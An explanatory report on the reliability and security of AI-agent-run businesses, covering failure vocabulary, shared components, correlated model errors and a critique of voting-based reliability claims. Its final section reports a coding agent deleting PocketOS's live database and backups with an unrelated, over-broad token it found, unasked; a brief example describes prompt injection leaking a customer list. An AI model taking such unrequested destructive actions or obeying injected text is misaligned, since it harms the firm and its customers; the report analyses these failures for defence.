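# Reliability and security of businesses run by AI agents

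## How a business run by AI agents is built and how it can fail

An agent-run business is a business, or a whole function of one, in which AI agents make and carry out most operating decisions. An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it plan, use tools, observe the result and repeat. Such a business can fail as any computer system can, when a component that everything relies on stops working or an intruder gets in. It can also fail in ways that resemble a badly run office. An agent may delete something it was fully authorized to change, another may adopt a wrong figure and build on it, or several may each follow their instructions and together produce something no one asked for.

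Few firms had gone this far by late 2026. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the market in mid-2026, drawing on consultations with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. Most agents either helped staff with work that a person or a test could check, such as code, or did one narrow job for customers under tight rules. Outside programming, companies rarely connected agents to each other on purpose. Some agents, however, act on live systems by themselves. Help-desk agents reset passwords and grant access, and the telephone company Telstra has tried incident-response agents that detect a network outage and move critical applications to healthy hardware.

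Andon Labs, a startup that lets AI agents run real businesses as an experiment, began with a vending machine in the office of the AI company Anthropic. Within a year, its agents were running a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, and a Stockholm café (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). In September 2026 it announced Pion, an agent meant to run any company, with access to email, phone, banking and a browser, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Another startup says it uses agents on a shared platform to run one consumer brand and several trial stores (Y Combinator, *Light Anchor*).

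Businesses run by AI agents make few sales. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a contest in which models devise their own businesses, the first eight web shops on display in early December had made between zero and four sales each, all at a loss. With so few transactions, it is hard to measure how often such businesses fail, because rare failures have little chance to show up.

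### The agent and the parts around it

Reid and colleagues call a program an agent if its model works in a loop. The model plans the next step of its task, the surrounding software carries out an action, the result goes back to the model as input, and the cycle repeats. ("Plans" is shorthand for producing output that people would associate with planning if a person had written it.) A fixed sequence of model calls has no such loop. It is easier to predict, but it cannot switch to another route when the first one fails.

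The model only produces output, and the *harness* is the software that runs the loop, turning that output into actions and the results back into input. The harness is also the natural place for a checkpoint where a person must approve actions. The *scaffold* supplies the tools, such as a browser, an email account or a payment service. Most of these tools require a credential, which is a password, key or token that authorizes its holder to act on a computer system, whether or not the action is sensible.

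An AI agent can lose track of earlier events because its model works from a context window, the stretch of text it can take in at one time. Older material survives only if the scaffold stores it and brings it back. Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Andon Labs' staff suspected this limit was behind needless purchases at the Stockholm café, whose agent lost past orders once they had left the window.

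Larger operations divide the work among several agents. Each of Andon Labs' shops and cafés has a lead agent, with sub-agents for procurement, customer messages and logistics. The lead agent is an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides work among other agents and collects their results. A handoff is the passing of a task, message or result from one agent to another, and it may be written as a loose paragraph or as a form with fixed fields. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that exchange messages, share data or act on the same environment. Agents can therefore belong to the same system without messaging each other. For example, if one agent writes to the stock record and another reads it, the first affects the second.

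### One order, step by step

Suppose a small firm sells printed mugs online. An orchestrator directs a sales agent, a purchasing agent and a dispatch agent, and one human worker prints and packs the mugs. On Monday a customer asks for 40 mugs with a company logo by Friday.

| Step | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiry | The sales agent reads the email, looks up price and stock, and sends a quote | Email service, model provider, price list, stock record |
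| Order | The customer accepts, and the sales agent hands the order to the orchestrator | A complete handoff, a memory of what the agent promised |
| Payment | The orchestrator sends a payment link and waits for confirmation | Payment processor, credential for the firm's account |
| Supply | The record shows 25 blank mugs, so the purchasing agent buys 15 more | Supplier's website, company card, spending limit |
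| Dispatch | The worker prints and packs, and the dispatch agent books a courier | The worker, the logo file, the address, the courier's booking system |
| Delivery | The courier reports delivery, and the orchestrator closes the order | Courier, tracking data, permission to change the stock record |

Much of the right-hand column lies outside the firm. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines one system's dependence on another as the extent to which the second system's dependability affects the first's. It defines trust as accepted dependence, and adds that the acceptance may be unthinking or unwilling. The less provision the first system makes for the second's failure, the more it trusts the second. The mug firm may never have decided to trust the courier's tracking page, but it does trust it if it has no other way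 to learn that a parcel has arrived. At Andon Market, the provision was a group of humans. Luna, the agent in charge, writes in *On Running a Real Business* that when a checkout tool broke, it could not work around the problem and called on its human board.

### Fault, error and failure

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between failures, errors and faults, three words that mean much the same thing in everyday speech. Their vocabulary goes back to a 1980 committee. A *failure* is an event in which the service the user receives departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

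The mug firm's purchasing agent has instructions to log a purchase as soon as it has sent the supplier's order form. This instruction is a fault, but it lies dormant for months because the form always goes through. One Monday the supplier's website times out, and the agent logs 15 blank mugs that the supplier won't send. The stock record now contains an error. No alarm goes off, so the error stays latent and the orchestrator confirms delivery for Friday. The failure happens on Friday, when the customer opens a box with only 25 mugs.

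An error does not always lead to a failure. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried out Vendo, an Andon Labs agent assigned to buy supplies for attendees. Lichtenberg writes that Vendo, faced with dozens of simultaneous requests, lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. The night before the event it ordered everything in a rush, and the goods arrived just in time. The false records were errors, but the late orders kept them from causing a delivery failure. The underlying fault is more debatable. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson blamed too many parallel tasks. The design could equally be at fault, since it apparently let the agent's own note count as proof of purchase, and a firm can change that without waiting for a better model.

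When one component fails, it passes a fault to whatever relies on it, which can then fail too. This can happen at every handoff between agents. It helps if the failure is *signalled*, as when a broken payment tool returns an error message. The short box of mugs was an unsignalled failure, which went unnoticed until somebody counted. Language models are prone to unsignalled failures because, as Reid and colleagues note, they fabricate answers and often misstate their confidence.

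All this assumes that someone has defined correct service. Under the 2004 definitions, a service also fails if it meets its specification but the specification did not describe the job. An agent's specification may be only a few sentences long. If the mug firm's instructions don't cover partial deliveries, then delivering 25 mugs on Friday and 15 on Monday may or may not be a failure, and the firm and its customer will probably disagree about it.

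### Reliability, availability, security and resilience

Avižienis and colleagues define availability as readiness for correct service and reliability as continuity of correct service. If the model provider goes down on Monday evening and the customer has to wait until morning for an answer, the shop is unavailable, even though it has done nothing wrong. A shop that answers within seconds at any hour but wrongly ships 25 mugs has a reliability problem instead.

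A long process is hard to make reliable because every step has to succeed. If each of the six steps succeeds in 99 orders out of 100, and the steps fail independently, a whole order succeeds with probability 0.99⁶, or about 94%. At 95% a step, that falls to about 74%. In practice, the steps do not fail independently, because several of them use the same model and the same stock record. Failures therefore cluster, so more orders succeed on an ordinary day than these figures imply, but a shared fault can make a whole day's orders fail at once.

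A system is secure if no one accesses or handles its state without authorisation. Security combines confidentiality, integrity (here, no unauthorised alterations) and availability to authorised users. The firm can deliver all 40 mugs on time and still suffer a security failure. For example, the logo file might contain text that the sales agent treats as an instruction (a prompt injection), leading it to send the customer list to a stranger.

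Resilience, in common engineering use, is the ability to maintain acceptable service through a disturbance and recover afterwards. It is not on the 2004 list of attributes, but Laprie later adopted it in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* as a framework for the problems of ubiquitous computing. If the payment processor fails on Monday afternoon, a resilient firm reserves the mugs, sends an invoice for a bank transfer, and reconciles its accounts once the processor is back. In the older vocabulary, the bank transfer is a *degraded mode* and the return to normal is *service restoration*.

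Improving one property can worsen another. If the dispatch agent must stop whenever a customer changes the delivery address, theft becomes harder, but customers who have just moved also have more trouble getting their orders.

### Accidents, attacks and interaction effects

The customer who received 25 mugs cannot tell why 15 are missing, and at first the firm may not know either. If the false entry in the stock record was the cause, the shortage was an accident, meaning that nobody introduced the fault to do harm. The firm can deal with accidents through ordinary engineering, by measuring how often they happen, finding the cause, adding a check and correcting the record.

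But someone posing as the customer may have written in to have 15 of the mugs sent elsewhere. Attackers look for missing checks, so a low failure rate in testing offers little reassurance. Limiting what a single message can trigger helps more.

The business can also fail without any agent making a mistake. Suppose the sales agent may sell any mug that the record shows as unpacked, and the dispatch agent packs express orders first. On Thursday an express order for 15 comes in, the sales agent accepts it, and the dispatch agent fills it from the shelf. Both agents followed their instructions. This is emergent behaviour, which arises from interaction between agents and does not appear when engineers test each one alone. Reid and colleagues argue that such failures cannot be broken down into failures of individual agents, so governance has to cover the whole system. Here, engineers would need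 to add a shared rule that reserves stock at payment and test the agents together.

The categories overlap. An outside attack usually needs a *vulnerability*, which Avižienis and colleagues define as an internal fault that lets an external fault cause harm, so a firm that removes accidental faults also removes some of the weaknesses attackers could use. Their term "interaction fault" is broader, covering any fault that reaches a system from its surroundings during use, including both intrusions and operator mistakes.

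### Who governs the agents

The repairs a firm can make depend on whose agents are involved. Reid and colleagues sort systems into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent and can set or change each one's permissions, as the mug firm can with its own four. Under *federated governance*, several organisations bring agents into a shared setting with agreed rules. The mug firm would be in this tier if it sold through a marketplace that set terms for sellers' agents and settled disputes. In an *open environment*, no one governs the whole system, and an agent may meet others it can find out almost nothing about. A firm that rents a model from an AI vendor can still be in the first tier, because Reid and colleagues treat the firm and vendor as jointly running one agent.

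They also write that an organisation enters the outer tiers by choosing to operate there. This is true only in a weak sense, since having a public email address counts as choosing, and they warn in the same report that firms may assign systems built to deal with customers or suppliers to the wrong tier. The person who wants 40 mugs may be using a personal shopping agent built on OpenClaw, a free open-source framework. The supplier may have an agent answering its orders. In either case, an agent that the mug firm does not control has joined the system, though the messages look the same as before. Tests designed for a human at the other end, with a human's speed and patience, no longer cover everything that can happen.

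The firm also can't reverse a transaction on its own when the other agent belongs to someone else. In a hypothetical example from the same report, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, realises that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating with a seller's agent. The purchasing agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company's staff could cancel the purchase if both agents belonged to the company, but here they have to go through the marketplace's dispute process, and on the open internet there may be no such process.

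Some payment systems, such as Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, now let merchants recognise when an agent rather than the cardholder made a purchase. An ordinary email enquiry doesn't show whether an agent sent it. Reid and colleagues advise firms in open environments to assume that any counterpart may be hostile. This advice probably also applies to many firms that believe they are dealing only with people.

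## Single points of failure and the limits of redundancy

A single point of failure is a component whose failure stops or corrupts the whole system. The mug firm probably has several, even though it divides its work among four agents, because all four may run on the same model, log in through the same identity system and read the same stock record. An office that uses one model for sales, buying and dispatch can lose all three on the same day, which rarely happens when a different person does each job.

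### What the functions share

The functions of an agent-run firm are likely to share seven components, including an identity system, which issues and checks credentials, and a cloud region, which is a group of data centres in one area that a cloud company runs as a unit.

| Shared component | If it stops | If it goes wrong silently |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Every agent stops until the firm switches to another model | After an update, every agent misreads the same kind of order in the same way |
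| Model provider | All calls to the model fail, or the provider suspends the firm's account | The provider sends requests to a weaker model, and work gets worse in every function |
| Orchestrator | Agents finish their current tasks and receive no new ones | It drops or duplicates tasks, or closes orders that nobody has filled |
| Identity system | No agent can log in, including one sent to repair the fault | It gives an agent too much access, or accepts a credential that the firm has cancelled |
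| Memory store | Agents lose past orders and promises | One false record reaches every agent that reads it |
| Cloud region | Everything hosted there goes offline, including any backups kept there | Data arrives late, and agents sell stock that has already gone |
| Payment account | The firm can neither collect money nor pay suppliers | The firm pays twice, or pays the wrong party |

The model and its provider are separate entries because a firm can lose either one alone. A provider may retire a model while its service keeps running. If the provider goes down instead, another company may still host the same model, at least if the model's weights are public.

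A component that stops is easier to handle than one that gives wrong answers, because software can notice that no answer has come back and switch to a spare. The failures in the right-hand column, like the short box of mugs, produce no signal, so nothing triggers the switch. To catch them, a firm needs something that checks the work, and in an agent-run firm the checker is often another model. Redundancy therefore has to catch wrong answers as well as keep the business running, and it is much better at keeping the business running.

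### The product rule

If a system needs every one of its components, and they fail independently, its availability is the product of theirs:

A = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

Engineers call such components "in series", whether or not work passes through them in order. Suppose the mug firm needs its model provider, cloud region and payment account, and each is available 99.9% of the time. The firm is then available 0.999³ of the time, or about 99.7%. It would be down for about 26 hours a year, compared with 9 if it depended on a single component. With all seven components from the table at 99.9%, downtime would be about 61 hours a year.

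The 94% chance of success for the mug firm's six-step order comes from the same rule. For a job of 100 steps, each still 99% reliable, *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance at 36.6%.

Downtime hours are a crude measure because the rule counts an hour lost at 4 a.m. in February the same as an hour lost the week before Christmas. The rule also assumes that components fail independently, but components in the same cloud region tend to fail together, as do steps that share a model.

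A spare, by contrast, reduces downtime. If either of two model providers can do the job, and each is unavailable 0.1% of the time, both are down together for one millionth of the year, or about 32 seconds. This is the best case for redundancy, and it also assumes that the providers fail independently.

### Could one failure ruin the firm?

The argument that a single failure could disable an entire agent-run firm rests on four premises, all of which must hold: the firm's functions share components, agents act faster than people can intervene, no staff remain to take over, and some actions cannot be undone. If agents act slowly, somebody can step in before much has happened. If every action is reversible, the firm loses only the time it takes to clean up, even after a fast failure.

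The functions of a business run by AI agents share components, which can create single points of failure. Ordinary firms have this problem too. They depend on cloud companies, and many depend on one bookkeeper who knows where everything is. The outage at Amazon's cloud company, AWS, in October 2025 is an example. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, it lasted about fourteen and a half hours, from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day. InfoQ (2025) traces it to a latent defect in the automation that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database service. Programs could no longer find the database, and other AWS services that relied on it failed in turn. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

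Ordinary firms also depend on cloud services and key employees, but an outage can do more damage to a firm run by agents. When a cloud region fails, an ordinary firm loses its tools but still has employees who can answer the phone, apologise and write orders on paper. A firm whose agents all run in that region loses its workforce as well. A model has one advantage over a key employee such as a bookkeeper, because it doesn't fall ill or join a competitor. But if all the agents use the same model, losing it stops all of them at once, whereas a sales clerk can keep working when the bookkeeper leaves.

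**Agents act faster than people can intervene.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Reid and colleagues cite, finds that people have fewer opportunities to step in when agents fail. The clearest example of the potential cost didn't involve a language model. Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a fault in its automated order router.

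*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an SEC order, describes how a technician missed one of eight servers when Knight was installing new code. That server still held a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once activated it. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that stopped the old function when an order was complete, and had never retested the function. When trading opened, the server received 212 small customer orders and kept sending shares to market for each of them, without tracking how many it had already traded. This produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

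Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails mentioning the disabled function, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. As trading began, senior employees watched a huge position build up in one account. That account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the software that sent orders, so a person had to notice the breach, work out its source and decide what to switch off.

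Some systems do fail too fast for people to step in, but that is partly a design choice. An automatic limit works as fast as the system it restrains, and Knight Capital lacked one where it was needed. Many agent-run businesses are also much slower. The owners of a café that makes fewer than ten sales a day have plenty of time to notice a problem at the till, though they have much less if the agent is transferring money or changing prices across a whole catalogue.

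The agent-run businesses described so far still involve people, but those people can take over from the agents only if they know how to run the business and have practised doing it. Andon Market's agent could call on a human board when its checkout tool broke, and the mug firm has a worker who prints and packs. That worker may not know the suppliers' passwords, or which customers have been promised a delivery date, if this information is kept only in the agents' memory store.

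The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 illustrates how much recovery can depend on people. CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows computers, and on 19 July it distributed a faulty update that made them crash. Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million machines, and the insurance company Parametrix estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many of the machines could not start up far enough to receive a correction, and the affected firms' technicians spent days repairing them by hand.

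The usual argument for treating software agents as their own replacement staff is that a firm can copy and restart them at almost no cost. Restarting fixes faults in an agent's running state, such as a crashed program or a context window full of confusing material, but not faults that the copies share. A restarted purchasing agent has the same model and instructions as before, and reads the same false stock record. Restoring an earlier version (a rollback) helps only if that version was good. Knight's engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, but this left the old function active on those servers too, and they began to send erroneous orders like the eighth.

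Copying agents also requires working infrastructure. InfoQ notes that the AWS outage affected the launch of new virtual machines, among other services. A firm whose agents went down in that region would have been unable to recover by starting new ones there.

**Some actions cannot be undone.** This is the least disputed premise, and it also applies to ordinary firms. Extra copies of an agent cannot bring back a payment, a confidential email or a parcel that has already been sent. Knight's loss came from having to get rid of shares it had never wanted, because it could not simply cancel its trades.

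The damage from irreversible actions depends on their size and on how many happen before something stops them. For payments, a rough upper limit on the loss is the agent's maximum spending rate multiplied by the time until somebody or something intervenes. Knight's router could lose $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. If the mug firm's bank enforces a card limit of $500 a day and nobody looks at the account from Friday evening to Monday morning, the purchasing agent can waste perhaps $1,500, a loss the firm would survive.

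The premises show that a single failure could ruin a firm, but not that this is likely. They apply best to a firm whose agents quickly commit large sums with no enforced ceiling, and whose remaining people don't know how it works. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) that the losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy. The company did not quite fail, and within a year it had combined with a competitor. None of the three precedents involved an agent-run business. They are evidence about shared components and automated speed, which such a business would also have, but they don't show how often it would fail.

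### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

The standard remedy for a single point of failure is a second component that can do the same job. Nuclear engineers learned early that this often protects less than expected, because one flood, one bad batch of parts or one mistaken maintenance procedure can disable both the main pump and its spare. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once for one shared reason. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022), a study of digital control systems, adds a second element, the *coupling mechanism* through which the shared cause reaches each component. This might be the room where two pumps stand or the stock record that two agents both read.

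The beta-factor model is a simple way to estimate the damage. It divides each component's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that strike all the components together, and the remaining 1 − β comes from causes that strike each one separately. If each of two components fails with probability p, both fail with probability of about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If two AI checkers each wrongly approve 5% of bad orders and their errors are independent, both will approve the same bad order 0.25% of the time (0.05²). If 30% of each checker's errors instead come from a shared cause (β = 0.3), that cause leads both to approve 1.5% of bad orders (0.3 × 5%). Their separate errors coincide on about another 0.12% (0.035²). In total, both checkers approve about 1.6% of bad orders, more than six times the rate for independent errors.

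Almost all of that 1.6% comes from the shared part, which in this model stays at 1.5% no matter how many checkers are added. A third checker with the same β would shrink the separate part to almost nothing, so adding more after that would have almost no benefit.

The same problem affects the two model providers from earlier. If a tenth of their downtime has a common cause, such as a cloud region that both rent, they are down together for about 53 minutes a year instead of the 32 seconds expected if their failures were independent. The second provider is probably still worth buying, since a firm with only one would face nearly nine hours of downtime a year.

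β is hard to choose, and the 30% above is only an illustration. A firm that picks a small β because its two models have different brand names is assuming, without evidence, that they share few failures.

### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On the Helm leaderboard, a public ranking, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they had chosen the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company matched more often. So did more accurate models, even when they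 came from different companies and had different designs.

When both models failed, they failed in the same way 60% of the time. A beta factor is the share of one component's failures that have a cause that also brings down the other. The 60% can't be used as the beta factor in the formula above, because it doesn't measure how often the models fail together. Two models could both be wrong on only one question in a million and still choose the same wrong option every time that happened.

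If two checkers can only approve or reject an order, they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, so their matching rate is 100% even if their errors are independent. Using 60% as β for the two 5% checkers would give a joint error rate of 3%, which the leaderboard data does not support. The 60% does help to estimate how many joint errors stay hidden when answers can vary. If two models are both wrong in 1.6% of cases and match in 60% of those, about 1% of cases contain an error that comparing answers cannot reveal. In the other 0.6%, the models disagree, so somebody can investigate.

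To get the joint error rate itself, one needs to know how strongly the errors coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for two models that judge the same false claims. If the models accept such claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

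For two checkers with 5% error, a correlation of about 0.29 gives the same 1.6% chance that both are wrong as a β of 30%. One set of tests on 15 models with public weights found an average correlation of 0.25 between text answers, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. Other studies have found higher values, so a β of 30% is not an absurd guess. It is still a guess, because these correlations come from tests on which models err far more than 5% of the time, and correlation can change with the error rate.

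Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, examined a larger panel. Nine models from seven families (a family is a line of related models, usually from one developer) each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. For the right answer, Kohli used the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes, where k is the number of voters:

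k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

As the number of models (k) grows, the number of effectively independent votes approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the models' errors, so no number of similar models would provide more than about 2.6 independent votes. The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% if they had voted independently. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation further.

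These sentence pairs were hard, and many were ambiguous even to people, but that only partly explains why the models made mistakes on the same ones. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth fewer than three votes. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people judging the full set are worth four to six.

The correlation between pairs of models does not determine how often a whole panel fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves that two panels of three or more models can have identical error rates and identical pairwise correlations, yet differ in how often every member is wrong. This rate limits the accuracy of any system that selects one of its members' answers, whether by vote or by choosing a model for each question, because such a system cannot be right when all of them are wrong. Chen ran 67 models from 21 providers on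 330 maths problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. With so few failures, the true rate could lie anywhere from 3% to 8%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations had predicted about 2%.

Voting may also fall well short of that ceiling. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

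### The reliability claims of the Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent*, which Patel and colleagues at Lyzr published in January 2026, makes the most ambitious case for voting. Its name comes from a manufacturing standard that allows at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities. The system breaks a job into small actions with checkable answers, such as extracting the line items from an invoice. Five agents perform each action separately, software groups the answers that mean the same thing, and the largest group wins. If no group is large enough, the system adds agents, up to thirteen.

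The headline claim is that thirteen agents that each err 5% of the time reach 3.4 errors per million actions, 14,700 times better than one such agent. Under independence, the chance that a majority of n agents err is

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k that makes a majority

If five agents each make errors 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be wrong 0.116% of the time, as Patel and colleagues calculate. With thirteen agents, the error rate in theory falls to about one per million, below the standard of 3.4 per million.

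According to the appendix, the defect rates follow directly from this formula, so they are calculated, not counted from errors in finished work. To show by counting, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was no higher than 3.4 per million, a firm would need nearly 900,000 consecutive actions without an error.

The paper itself considers what happens if errors are correlated. It treats a fraction ρ of cases as ones where all the agents are right or wrong together, which is a beta-factor model in all but name, and bounds the system's error rate by

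(1 − ρ) × (error rate under independence) + ρp

Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. With p at 5%, the shared term in their formula alone is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, which is more than a thousand times the headline figure.

They nevertheless conclude that the system could tolerate a correlation of up to about 0.99, apparently because of an algebra error. Their expression for the largest tolerable correlation actually gives one minus that value. Solved correctly, their bound allows a correlation of at most about 0.00005 with thirteen agents. With eleven agents, the number in their example, the system misses the target even if the agents' errors are fully independent.

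The correlation of 0.08 is probably too low for a thirteen-agent vote. The evaluation used three models, and the system reuses models when it needs more agents than it has models. If thirteen votes are spread as evenly as possible over three models, more than a quarter of all pairs of votes come from the same model. For those pairs, the paper reports a correlation of 0.18, even when the randomness of the output was varied. Kohli's correlation of 0.39, from a different and harder task, would imply almost 20,000 errors per million.

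The way the system adds agents is also a problem. Under the published rule, an answer wins as soon as it has 60% of the votes, so three matching wrong answers from the first five agents would be enough, and the other eight agents would never run. The paper's worked examples seem to use a stricter rule, since they add more agents after a four-to-one vote. But no voting threshold helps when all five agents make the same mistake, which is common when their errors are correlated.

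The design is still useful despite these problems. An error rate of 4,000 per million would be about one-twelfth that of a single agent at 5%. Voting suits small actions with definite answers, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot correct a bias that every agent shares. In one of their examples, the agents disagreed about how serious a security report was, and a person then reviewed it. This use of voting doesn't depend on the error calculation for thirteen agents. Disagreement is an easy-to-detect sign that something needs review, although agreement is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

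### What different models can and cannot fix

Using models from different providers works best against outages. If one provider goes down, retires a model or suspends the firm's account, the agents can switch to another. For this purpose, the second model only has to be available and good enough, even if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The firm has to test its instructions and tools on the second model in advance and check that the two providers don't depend on the same cloud region, or the backup may not work when it is needed.

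The benefit is smaller and less certain against wrong answers. A different model can catch mistakes specific to the first, such as those caused by a bad update, and Chen finds that a diverse group beats repeated answers from one model if its members are equally good. A manager agent built on the same model as its subordinate lacks even this advantage. But the choice of model family seems to matter less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues ran tests that used the models' internal activity as well as their text. With one method of reading that activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

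Their formula explains why. The first term, p₁p₂, depends only on how often each model errs, and a modest drop in correlation cannot make up for a checker that is wrong more often. A firm choosing between a more accurate checker from the same family and a weaker one from another should probably test both on its own past orders and count the errors each shares with the model it checks, since those are the errors that matter to the firm.

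Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, both are wrong about the same one. The rate at which this happens is a minimum for their rate of shared errors. The true rate can be much higher, because the test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

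Agents that see each other's answers may also drift towards agreement, which makes them less independent. Even if they never communicate, they may all rely on the same faulty record or instruction, and adding more models doesn't fix that. Suppose the mug firm adds a second model from another provider to confirm that each order is complete. The stock record wrongly shows that 15 extra mugs have arrived, so the second model agrees with the first that 40 mugs went into the box. Scales at the packing bench would work better, because 15 missing mugs make the parcel about five kilograms too light.

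## Agents that destroy data or services while using valid access

An agent can do serious damage even when every component works as intended. For example, it can use a valid credential to delete a database the firm needs. The receiving system accepts the request, and monitoring software is unlikely to flag it because it looks like any other authorised request. A backup doesn't protect the data if the same credential can delete it too.

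Most known cases come from software development, where firms have given agents broad access to live systems. None of these firms was an agent-run business in the strict sense, but such a business would have to give its agents similar access and would have fewer people to notice what they did with it.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, replied on its blog with Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on most of the sequence of events but disagree about some of the causes.

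The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them, when it found that a login credential did not match the one the system expected. It tried to fix the error by deleting a *volume*, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a customer's data, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

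The agent needed a Railway token to delete the volume, which held the live database, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for everything else in PocketOS's account, including deleting live data. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

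The backups seemed to have been deleted with it. According to Railway's documentation, as quoted by Crane, wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and the newest copy he could find was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers no longer had an account in the restored database, although the payment processor was still billing them.

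Railway recovered the data on Sunday from the "disaster backups" it keeps at another site for all its customers, in case of a fire or a hardware failure. The deletion had not affected those backups. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane confirmed the recovery. Crane had waited more than 30 hours without learning whether Railway could recover anything, but once he and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, were in contact, the restoration took 30 minutes. PocketOS's lasting loss therefore seems to have been a weekend of disrupted business, and most of the delay was organisational.

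Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been restricted. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to do this, so every token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab says that Railway offers narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single project or to one environment within it, and that this token had the widest access available. He also concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. If he is right, Crane was wrong about what Railway offered but had good reason to complain that nobody warned him. The Daily WTF, a site that collects software blunders, also faulted PocketOS for where it kept the token.

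Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of accident. When a person deleted a volume through its website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing the data, so the customer could change their mind. The older programming interface that the agent used had no such delay, but Railway has since added one.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote what he calls a confession, which said that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. This is weak evidence about the cause, although Crane treats it as the agent "on the record". A model asked to explain a past action produces a plausible explanation from the text in its context. Server logs can confirm which request the agent sent, but they can't show why it sent it.

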